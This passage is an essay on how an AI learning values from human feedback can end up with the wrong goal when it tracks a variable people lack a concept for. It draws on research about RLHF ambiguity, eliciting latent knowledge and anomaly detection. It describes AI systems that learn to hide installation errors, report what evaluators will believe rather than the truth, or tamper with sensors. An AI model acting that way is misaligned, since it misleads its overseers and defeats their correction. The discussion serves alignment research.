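This is also why regret, the value an agent loses by following the best plan for the wrong goal, can be arbitrarily large. If the true goal is H + 2k(L − 0.5) and the AI acts on goal A, it picks plan X and loses (0.8 + k) − (0.9 − k) = 2k − 0.1. The loss is 1.9 when k is 1 and 199.9 when k is 100, and human answers don't limit how large k can be.

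### When the ambiguity disappears

A non-zero kernel doesn't always leave any ambiguity, and two software examples from Lang and colleagues show the difference.

In the CUDA example, dangerous ambiguity remains even when the learner knows M exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the human's choices reveal only an average of the values of these two outcomes. The paper sets both values at 11. If the human considers the outcomes equally likely, the choices fit equally well with a value of 111 for success with errors suppressed and −89 for success without. An agent trained on those values would hide its errors.

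In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so its log looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after Python. Here the ambiguity vanishes, because rewards add up over time and the human can see the necessary pieces elsewhere. The learner can work out the value of stopping after Python in this way:

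1. Take the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, which the log shows.
2. Subtract the value of failing at NumPy straight away, which the log also shows.
3. Add the value of doing nothing.

The failures cancel, leaving the value of installing Python and stopping. The human's choices give the average value of the two outcomes that look alike, so once the learner knows the value of one, it can calculate the value of the other.

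Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated human whose beliefs were available to the program. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings they tried. A version that took the human's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA case, it still learned to hide errors because of the remaining ambiguity. They attribute one of the three successes, also in a CUDA case with ambiguity, to luck. Even a correct model of the human doesn't guarantee an improvement. They describe another case in which some of the returns that fit the human's answers lead to worse behaviour than doing what looks best to the human.

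The NumPy trick can't help in the hospital example, because it depends on finding other observations in which the confusing parts appear separately. If the overseers' expectation of L is 0.5 whatever they observe, then 2(L − 0.5) has an expected value of zero on every day of every patient's stay, so the total is also zero. Following patients for years would make no difference unless L eventually affected something the overseers could describe.

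Nobody can read M directly off a person, so the learner's version of it may be slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in M causes only a small error in the inferred return. That result does not cover the hospital example, which is ambiguous. Suppose the learner thinks overseers expect L in 55% of well patients and 45% of ill ones, when they really don't associate L with health at all. It will then expect a slightly stronger preference for well patients under B (a gap of 1.2) than under A (a gap of 1). The real gap is 1 under both goals, so with enough answers this small mistake would make the learner certain of A.

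### Overseers with no belief about L

The belief matrix M represents overseers who see a well patient as believing that L is 1 with probability 0.5. But people with no concept of L don't have any belief about it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

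Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop that suggestion. They start with a list of features that the human cares about. Every possible course of events contains each feature to some degree, and its true value is the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by a weight:

true value = Σ (how much of feature i is really present) × wᵢ.

The human gives a rating based on what seems to be present:

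rating = Σ (how much of feature i the human believes is present) × wᵢ.

The learner has the ratings and both sets of amounts, and must infer the weights. The goal remains ambiguous if some change in the weights would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some possible course of events.

In one of their examples, a person rates pieces of code on four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability that the person doesn't notice. Because the person never believes a vulnerability is present, the weight on vulnerabilities is multiplied by zero in every rating. The ratings therefore fit any value of that weight, and the learner could end up rewarding vulnerabilities.

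They then add one more piece of code, with a vulnerability that the person notices. The person's rating of this code determines the missing weight, which removes the ambiguity even though the person still overlooks the other vulnerability. One such rating is enough, provided the learner knows which vulnerability the person noticed and which they missed. L is different because the overseers have never noticed it, and no patient in the records can change that.

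Applying this model to the hospital requires a decision about whether L belongs on the list of features.

If the list contains only H, goal B isn't a candidate. Lang and Forré assume the true value depends only on the human's features, so anything people have no concept of gets no weight. A few ratings then fix the weight of H, and the ambiguity is zero. But the choice of list, not the overseers' answers, ruled out B.

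If the list contains both H and L, L is in the same position as the vulnerability that nobody notices. Its weight can be anything, so the ambiguity returns.

Having no belief about L is also different from having a belief of 0.5. In the earlier case, L is 1 in 80% of well patients and 20% of ill ones. If the overseers' values reflected these averages, they would choose a well patient over an ill one with probability 0.90 under goal B and 0.73 under goal A. If L plays no part in their judgement, the probability is 0.73 under both goals. A learner that observes 73% and assumes the overseers' values reflect the averages will count this as strong evidence for A. For people with no belief about L, the second condition of the original argument is unnecessary, because the weight of L can't affect their answers however L is distributed.

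Lang and Forré recognise that nobody has an explicit list of human features. They propose using a richer model that "covers" the human one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the human model allows. A model does this if a linear translation takes its features to the human's and also converts the beliefs correctly. They suggest that the internal features of large AI models might be rich enough. If a covering model has no ambiguity, it leads to the correct values even though the designer never learns the human's features.

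The AI's own model covers the overseers' model in this sense, because dropping L from the pair (H, L) leaves H. But Lang and Forré prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, and here the AI's model has more. With more features, the designer is less likely to leave out something people care about, but some of the added features have weights that no human answer can determine.

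Restricting the weights in advance removes this kind of ambiguity in one case. In a tiny simulated world, a hand should press a button, and the human watches from below and can't distinguish some scenes from their mirror images. If the learner allows mirror-image scenes to have different rewards, it can add 1 to the reward for pressing in one scene and subtract 1 in its mirror image without changing any of the human's ratings. Goals A and B differ in this way. If the learner assumes that mirror images are equally good, the ambiguity disappears.

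That assumption is reasonable for a button, because people know what a mirror image is and don't care which way round the button is. The corresponding assumption for the hospital is that patients who differ only in L are equally good. This would select A, but nobody has considered L and decided that it doesn't matter. A general preference for simpler goals would also select A, and it would need a justification too.

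### An impossibility theorem for training on feedback

So far the learner has been trying to find out which goal is right. A related question is which goal an AI will acquire when developers train it on human feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this for an AI that answers questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use diagrams that show which variables cause which others, what the AI observes, and what determines its reward.

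They define a training environment as having "goal-environment ambiguity" between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every set of conditions available in training. Suppose a training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, the method might produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions change.

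The main theorem applies this to honesty. Suppose an evaluator marks the AI's answers and makes no mistakes in training, but would make some under certain other conditions. Then "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will believe" have the same optimal policies in training. A method that does not favor one capable agent over another may therefore produce one that simulates the evaluator. This formalizes the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault example. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

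The paper's title is stronger than its main theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely. The theorem also depends on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods surely favour some solutions over others, and if developers learned that theirs favoured honest ones, the theorem would no longer apply. It might also not cover a method that inspected the AI's internal workings instead of relying only on its behaviour.

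The theorem about learnable mistakes holds only under narrower conditions. For example, the AI's decision must not affect anything else that determines its reward. That condition is reasonable for a program that only answers questions, but not for one that treats patients.

More importantly for L, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the true model of the environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them in a language shared with the developers. They say this sets ontology mismatch aside. The theorem is therefore about hidden facts that the developers have the concepts to ask about. In one example, the developers can't see whether the sun was shining, but they know what sunshine is and can ask about it. The hospital overseers can't ask about L in any way that would help them, so even an AI that answered all their questions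 honestly could leave them unable to choose between A and B.

Friedl and colleagues' definition of ambiguity is still useful for the hospital. Suppose that none of the treatments available in training affects L. The same policies are then optimal for A and B, so the environment is ambiguous and training could produce an AI with either goal. Now suppose the developers add the treatment that leaves only 60% of patients well and sets L to 1 in everyone. An AI pursuing B chooses it, the overseers score the results 0.6 instead of 0.9, and training pushes the AI towards A. The environment is no longer ambiguous.

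But the overseers would have given the same scores if B were the right goal, so the extra training affects which goal the AI acquires but provides no evidence about which goal it should have. A developer who saw the AI's behaviour settle might easily conclude, wrongly, that the training had identified the right goal.

### Assumptions that a designer could drop

The limit is a theorem, so a designer can get round it only by breaking one of its assumptions. Four of them look vulnerable.

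**The overseers' concepts stay fixed.** The limit is exact only if the overseers have no sensitivity to L. Suppose they become slightly sensitive to it, so that their expectation of L is 0.55 when L is 1 and 0.45 when L is 0. If B is right, they now value plan X at 0.8 and plan Y at 0.9, and they choose X with probability 0.475 instead of 0.525. About 600 answers would then typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right goal. However, the learner's estimate of their sensitivity must be accurate. If it estimates this slight sensitivity and they have none, 600 answers will typically give the same odds in favour of A, whichever goal is right.

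**L has no effects that people can describe.** In the example, two patients who differ in L have the same describable state, now and later. If L changed a patient's chance of falling ill again next year, the overseers would have something to value.

Every query so far asks the overseers only about outcomes, namely which patient or plan is better. The overseers could also say how they want someone to decide about things they don't understand, and that answer needn't depend on the values they give to "well" and "ill".

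If all the evidence comes from answers, Bayes' rule leaves the odds on A and B unchanged. Other relevant evidence, such as evidence about how people come to value things, would count as much as it would have without the answers.

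## Asking about effects that humans can describe

The hospital example has so far assumed that L makes no difference to anything the overseers can describe, but a real variable would rarely be so isolated. The designer's main evidence that L is real is that the AI's forecasts get worse without it, and those forecasts concern things people can observe, such as test results and later visits. So L probably has some observable effects, and the designer can ask the overseers about those instead of about L.

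### Why consequences might be enough

In Christiano's example of the tiny machines, even a faithful translation into human terms shows humans in control of a world that the machines could take over. This seems at first to show that asking about effects humans can describe won't work, and Christiano originally expected it to be a severe problem. He later decided, tentatively, that as long as people and their tools can otherwise keep up with the AI, events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand.

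His main reason is that people can describe what they want to protect using concepts they already have. They want to stay safe and to work out what they value without interference. The machines can't prevent either without causing something that people could describe. Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that everyone had thought were random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Someone could look at a long run of these events and see that they favour paperclips, without knowing how the machines cause them.

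He also thinks the ignorance may be temporary. If people stay safe and keep thinking, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then decide what to do. This second reason depends on whether people can trust their later judgement, which the machines might also influence.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues similarly aim for "narrow" elicitation, which means getting an AI to honestly answer questions that already mean something to the human and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. They set aside disputes about definitions and don't expect the AI to explain new concepts. They also accept that important events may be so far beyond human understanding that people have "no way to ask about them at all".

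They think there is a good chance that this limited honesty is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. Borderline cases shouldn't matter much, because in a future that is going well, people are obviously alive and healthy, and if that becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong.

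By this standard, an honest hospital AI has no duty to mention L. It only has to answer truthfully when the overseers ask about something they understand, such as whether a treatment makes people ill.

### Asking why things still look the same

People who can't name the thing they are worried about can still ask about causal history, meaning the chain of events that produced what they see. Suppose the AI's forecast shows healthy-looking people going about their lives. The ordinary story is that the AI met their needs, they carried on as normal, and a working camera recorded it. Christiano and colleagues list other ways to get the same footage:

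- The data no longer come from the camera.
- The camera is pointing at a moving picture of people.
- The figures are automata, or actors trained to look happy.
- They are the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

Each alternative to the ordinary story breaks the normal chain of causes, and someone has to do extra work to hide the break. A video could show almost anything, so if it shows people having an ordinary day, someone made it look that way. An honest AI has to reveal that the ordinary story is false, but it doesn't have to explain the true one, which may involve technology that nobody understands.

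In one of their cases, the AI models the world as constantly changing physical fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. An overseer asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If somebody swapped it for an identical chair at 7:05, an honest AI can't say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it, even if the swap used principles that people don't understand. If somebody replaced it one tiny piece at a time, the AI needn't decide whether the result is the same chair, but it still can't say that nothing happened. The AI doesn't have to explain how either replacement worked.

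In another case, people ask an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so an honest AI doesn't have to settle whether this is one. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant descended from plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A strawberry that the AI assembled from atoms has no such history. The honest answer might be only that "something beyond your ken happened", but that is enough for someone who wanted fruit from a plant to know they didn't get it.

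The verdicts on miasma and on Bob follow the same pattern. An honest AI has to reject miasma as the cause when a terrorist poisoned the guests, and it has to reject school as the reason Bob said "Paris". But it can attribute his random 7 to chance without mentioning the machines.

L could easily go unnoticed in the same way as the machines behind Bob's 7. If an overseer asks why a patient looks as healthy as she did yesterday, an honest AI can answer that she recovered and has stayed well, which is true whether L is 0 or 1. If ten years later she develops an illness that people normally attribute to bad luck, "bad luck" is still an acceptable answer. To uncover L's influence, the overseers would have to ask how often such illnesses follow each treatment.

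### Valuing L for its effects and valuing L itself

Suppose the AI predicts that patients with L at 1 have a 30% chance of a certain illness in ten years, and patients with L at 0 have a 10% chance. If each illness reduces value by 1, on the scale where being well today is worth 1, then changing L from 0 to 1 reduces value by 0.2 per patient on average. The overseers have no concept of L, but they know what the illness is and can say how bad it would be.

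Goals A and B now both need a term for the later illness. A third goal, C, is also useful, one that penalizes L itself and gives no weight to the illness.

| Goal | Cost of an illness in ten years | Weight on L itself | Value of changing L from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Goals A and C rank treatments identically as long as nothing except L affects the later illness. If someone invented a vaccine against that illness, the two goals would favor different actions. An AI with goal A would give everyone the vaccine and then stop avoiding L, while an AI with goal C would have no reason to give the vaccine and would keep avoiding L.

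An ordinary disambiguation query can distinguish A from C. The designer shows the overseers two patients who are well today, one of whom will certainly fall ill in ten years. Under the logistic rule for human choice, overseers who assign the illness a utility of −1 pick the other patient with probability 0.73, while overseers who don't care about it choose at random. Fewer than 30 answers will typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct hypothesis. If the designer used the real risks, 30% and 10%, reaching those odds would take about 600 answers, so exaggerating the difference greatly reduces the number of answers needed.

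If the overseers say that the illness makes an outcome worse by 1, their answers rule out C but leave A and B. Changing L from 0 to 1 loses 0.2 under A and gains 1.8 under B. The difference is 2, as it was before anyone knew about the illness. Answers about the illness can't reduce this difference, because A and B both deduct the same amount for the illness, which cancels when you subtract one goal from the other.

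You can often find out whether people value something for itself by asking if they would still want it without its effects. To learn whether a miser loves gold or only what it buys, you could ask whether he would want a chest of it on an island with nothing for sale. For L, you could ask the overseers which patients they would prefer if everyone had had the vaccine. But the patients' descriptions would then be identical, and the overseers would be indifferent because they can't detect the one thing that still differs.

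A learner that wrongly assumes the overseers can see L might treat their preference for lower-risk patients as evidence against B, although the illness is equally bad under both goals.

L's link to the illness doesn't show whether the overseers value L, either. If half of all patients have L at 1, then 75% of those who later fall ill have it at 1, compared with about 44% of those who don't. If B were right and the overseers' values somehow reflected these averages, they would count the illness as a loss of only 0.375, because it tends to accompany something valuable. But a goal that ignores L and counts the illness as a loss of 0.375 would predict the same answers.

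Christiano's claim therefore works for goals that value L only for its effects on people. For goal B, the claim is circular, because under B a change in L matters even if it has no consequences that anyone can understand. Christiano and colleagues do recognise that some judgements, such as whether an alien form of life is morally valuable, might require concepts that humans don't currently have, and they would leave such questions to wiser people in the future.

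### Effects beyond the forecast

The overseers can consider the ten-year illness only because the AI has predicted it. An AI that forecasts only five years ahead would honestly report no effect. If a treatment changed L from 0 to 1 in each of a thousand patients, about 200 more of them would later fall ill, and the overseers would have given all their answers without taking this into account.

Christiano considers a similar case, in which the AI looks only a few weeks ahead but its tiny machines do their damage over decades. He replies that an AI that causes this kind of trouble, or that could prevent it, must be reasoning about the long term, however abstractly. People then need an honest version of that reasoning to answer their questions, but they still don't need to understand the machines.

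The AI might also leave the reasoning to computers made of the tiny machines. Christiano argues that the AI then either has abstract reasons to expect a certain result from those computers or is simulating what they compute. In either case, he thinks people could translate the relevant knowledge into human terms, though he grants that this may raise serious problems.

This reply is much weaker for accidents. An AI with goal B would set L to 1 because it values L, and might never consider what happens in ten years, in which case it would have no long-range reasoning to question. "No effect" would only mean no effect within five years, and the overseers should be told exactly that.

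### Effects that look like noise

Other effects fall within the forecast but look like chance. A single illness is weak evidence about L, because one patient in ten would fall ill anyway. But an engineer who can't explain L can still sort patients by the AI's internal value for it and compare the groups. With 100 patients in each group, about 30 would fall ill in one and 10 in the other, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Small effects need far more data. If L raised the risk from 10% to 10.1%, each group would need more than 700,000 patients for the expected difference to reach even two standard deviations.

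The effect could also be a pattern that nobody thinks to count. Christiano and colleagues admit that their approach can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, but it can tell a world where people are safe for mysterious reasons from one where everyone is dead and the cameras show happy people.

One suggestion for dealing with clever plans is to compare the outcome of the AI's plan with the average outcome of alternatives that would have looked equally good to the human overseers beforehand. For example, the overseers might consider fifty treatments equivalent. If 49 of them lead to similar results over the years and the one the AI chose leads to something very different, the overseers have a reason to investigate, even if nobody can explain the difference.

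But sometimes the exceptional case is the good one. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can reason well only in the atmosphere they are used to, and that most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad. An average over possible atmospheres would then make the normal one look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions close to those in which humans have historically lived. This makes sense for air but is harder to apply to L, because nobody knows which values of L people are adapted to.

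### Effects that the AI misreports

Asking about the later illness instead of L replaces something humans have no concept of with a hidden fact they can describe. This helps, but a reporter that answers questions about hidden facts might be a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe.

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies much more directly here, because it assumes that the developers and the AI share the variable. A hospital AI that answered questions about effects perfectly during training might later report only the effects that its overseers would believe in.

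Some questions get reliable answers even if the reporter is a human simulator. The simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe bases its answers on the predictor's forecast of what people will observe. If accurate medical records will show the illness, the forecast should include those records, and a human who read them would believe them, so the simulator would report the illness. The designer could even read the forecast records directly, without using the reporter. The answers become unreliable when the records won't show the effect, perhaps because doctors will miss the illness or someone will alter the files.

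For effects that stay hidden, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining the predictor's workings instead of relying on a reporter. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond actually stayed in the vault and find an explanation of why the predictor predicts that it will appear on camera. In a simple version, the explanation is that light keeps bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that withstands small disturbances. Researchers would then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction.

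The explanation would fail if a robber tampered with the camera. It would fail even if he replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, because the swap would be a large disturbance and only careful engineering would have left the arrangement unchanged. The researchers wouldn't need to understand how he did it.

This approach assumes that tampering is conceptually distinct from the normal mechanism behind the forecasts. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines that assumption. L doesn't fit it well, because L was at 1 in half of the hospital's training cases. Its influence would therefore be part of the normal explanation and might never trigger an alarm. A new antibiotic might trigger one, because it makes patients well for a reason that doesn't appear in the old cases.

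The method is also far from ready. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors on models that researchers had trained to behave both normally and anomalously, and the detectors separated the two well on some tasks. These detectors flag unusual internal activity, which is easier than checking whether a full explanation still holds. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly paused the work while its researchers try to understand why models perform well.

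### Subtracting the effects

A designer can still learn a lot from effects that the AI can forecast and people can check. The following procedure separates these effects from any value L might have in itself.

1. List the describable differences between patients with L at 1 and patients with L at 0, using the AI's forecasts and past records. Note how far ahead the forecasts go, and which effects people will eventually be able to observe.
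2. Ask the overseers how much each effect matters, without mentioning L. Exaggerated differences give faster answers. If effects might interact, ask about them together, since an illness may matter more to someone who is already frail.
3. For each goal that survives, calculate the value of changing L from 0 to 1, then subtract the total value of the effects.
4. Compare the remainders. If they are equal, the goals don't disagree about L apart from its listed effects. If they differ, the disagreement is over L itself or over an effect missing from the list.

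In the example, the effects are worth −0.2. The remainder is −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0 for goal A and 1.8 − (−0.2) = 2 for goal B.

Before concluding that B rewards L for its own sake, the designer should check whether L leads to something good that isn't on the list. B might be rewarding L in place of that benefit, just as C penalised L in place of the illness. To account for the full 2 points, the benefit would have to be worth twice as much as making an ill patient well, for every patient whose L changes. People would probably notice a benefit that large if it occurred within the period they can observe. If a thorough search finds nothing, more questions about effects won't help, and the overseers would have to learn to recognise L before they could judge whether it has any value.

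## Teaching the human the missing concept and asking again

If no existing concept lets the overseers recognise L, the designer can try to teach them a new one. Once they can tell patients with L at 1 from patients with L at 0, they may be able to say which of two well patients they prefer. Before they learned the concept, asking them this gave the designer no information.

### Can science keep up with training?

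Christiano and colleagues examine this idea through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case in which the proposal fails. One such case is enough for the researchers to reject a proposal, because they want methods that work however capable the AI becomes, so a win for the breaker doesn't show that the proposal would usually fail.

The builder first suggests that a person operate the SmartVault's machinery and try to fool other people. The operator knows what happened, so he can correctly label scenes that would deceive an observer. The breaker replies that the operator can use only ideas that people already have. If he can think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred will match his labels. If the AI later tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about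 transistors that no human knows, the reporter will miss the tampering.

The builder then proposes using AI assistants to improve human understanding. The assistants would suggest hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results, so that people would learn new concepts nearly as fast as the AI does. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, though ensuring this is an unsolved problem.

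The breaker answers that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It makes whatever adjustments improve the predictions, whereas science adds ideas that people can follow. Assistants that could explain everything the AI had learned might therefore take far more computation to train than the AI itself, as in the future AlphaFold example. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training.

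This objection is weaker in the hospital example. The designer doesn't need to teach the overseers everything the AI knows, only L, the one variable on which goals A and B differ. But if L makes sense only in terms of other unfamiliar variables, the overseers will have to learn those too.

### A better model without the familiar concepts

The builder's next proposal, called imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to choose what people should learn. It has three steps:

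1. Define a space of possible changes to the human's model of the world.
2. Train a system to forecast what predictions a person, with AI help, would make after adopting each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions.

People would then adopt the winning model and use it to label scenes they couldn't understand before. The method is speculative, but the breaker again grants that it works and looks for a deeper problem.

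The search rewards only accurate predictions. The builder hopes it will add transistors to the human's model and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but the model that predicts best may contain neither. A person who adopted that model could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything.

The same thing could happen to the overseers. The model that best predicts tomorrow's blood tests might contain L and a hundred other quantities but neither "well" nor "ill". Overseers who learned it could recognise L, but they would have lost the terms in which they care about patients. A designer should therefore add L to the overseers' existing concepts, then check that they still judge ordinary cases as before.

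Some evidence suggests that a capable network can move away from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may still store these concepts in a form that is harder to read, so the result doesn't prove that the network discards them.

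Christiano and colleagues think people might still come to understand the best model when it is alien. They compare the situation to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves, but they could run the code and watch themselves walking around in the output. The true correspondence between the code and everyday things might be obvious once they found it, and their understanding might "click into place". That could take only a few years.

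They aren't satisfied with this hope, because nobody has described how people would recognise the right correspondence for an arbitrary model. Without such a description, people still have a model that predicts well and a set of concepts they can't find in it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studies AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

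They looked for each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the chosen continuation with worse ones and searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The vector therefore picks out something that is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives, or less present if the inequality is reversed.

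The researchers then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. As a comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
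- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns of activity that occur in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns that occur in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

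| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, since the usual formula applied to those rises and falls gives at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice the corrected standard error.

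The experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's ideas, so the lessons may not explain the whole gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the lessons may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

One of their examples illustrates what the players learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. Every part of this plan has a name in ordinary chess, although the combination surprised the experts. The concept seems closer to one that humans lack a word for than to a variable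 with no human counterpart.

Even so, Schut and colleagues admit that they can't easily say what this puzzle has in common with another from the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. This weakly suggests that people might learn to use a concept that nobody can define, which is encouraging for L.

The experiment is less informative about preferences. Everyone agrees that the aim of chess is to win, so a player who understands a plan can value it for the wins it brings, which is like valuing L for its effects. Under goal B, L is valuable in itself, and no agreed result shows whether the overseers are right to want it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also describes players who named AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it, so a person can notice an option without preferring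 it even when the goal is fixed.

The scoring rule would also be dangerous in a hospital. A chess player can safely treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer because AlphaZero wins. If the overseers were scored on whether they matched the AI's choice of treatment, an AI with goal B would teach them to choose L.

### New words for machine concepts

A taught concept is easier to ask about if it has a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. They accept that a long enough description in existing words may capture such a concept, but argue that people would struggle to think or talk with it. The word "house" lets us easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hard if we had to describe a house every time. A new word also reminds people that the machine's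 concept may differ from the familiar one it resembles.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of response.

In one experiment, researchers made a word for what the model Gemma rates as good. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote effusively when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was extremely "not good". On average, it scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. It usually gives a 4 whatever the response.

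A designer could train a word for L in the same way, then ask for patients who are well and have a lot of L, and use the results as teaching material. But the tiramisu example shows a risk that, if L's most extreme examples all come with effusive notes, the overseers will learn to recognise effusiveness instead of L. The experiment also shows only what Gemma rates highly. Nobody learned the concept or said whether they agreed with Gemma's ratings.

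The model can sometimes define the new word itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, then asked the model what each word meant. They checked each definition with a method they call plug-in evaluation, in which they put the definition in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

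On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples. The model's longer definitions closed 83%, and the first synonym it offered closed 25%. How well the definitions worked varied by concept. For a concept that made the model use the word "like" very often, the definition closed 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it.

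Hewitt and colleagues trained a word that produced single-sentence answers, and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a second model, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4. No human would guess why "lack" has this effect, and Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

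A definition of L could pass plug-in evaluation in the same way even if the overseers learn nothing from it. The people who will answer the query therefore have to take the test themselves.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, designed a test of this kind for groups of images that a neural network had formed by itself. They measure whether people who have seen a few examples can assign new images to the right group (learnability), and whether a short description works in place of the examples (describability). L might be learnable without being describable, so the designer should try examples even if every definition has failed.

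### From lessons to the query

The hospital's designer can combine these methods as follows.

1. **Find evidence in which L shows.** The usual notes are identical for patients who differ only in L, so the overseers need something richer, such as scans or raw measurements. They shouldn't simply see the AI's own value for L on a screen, because anyone can copy a number without learning what it stands for.
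2. **Teach with matched pairs.** Each pair contains one patient with L at 1 and one with L at 0 who are as alike as possible in every other way. The overseers guess which is which and then learn the answer. Half the pairs should be well and half ill, so that nobody mistakes L for health.
3. **Test on new patients.** The overseers sort 40 unfamiliar patients, half of them with L at 1, without being told how they are doing. The designer sets the pass mark in advance, for example at 36. They also repeat some ordinary judgements about health, to show that the lessons haven't disturbed their old concepts.
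4. **Test whether they can reason with L.** The designer asks them to predict something about L that the lessons left out. Someone might sort patients perfectly by a mark on a scan and have no idea what the mark means for anyone.
5. **Put the query.** The overseers choose between two well patients who differ in L and will have the same health in later life.

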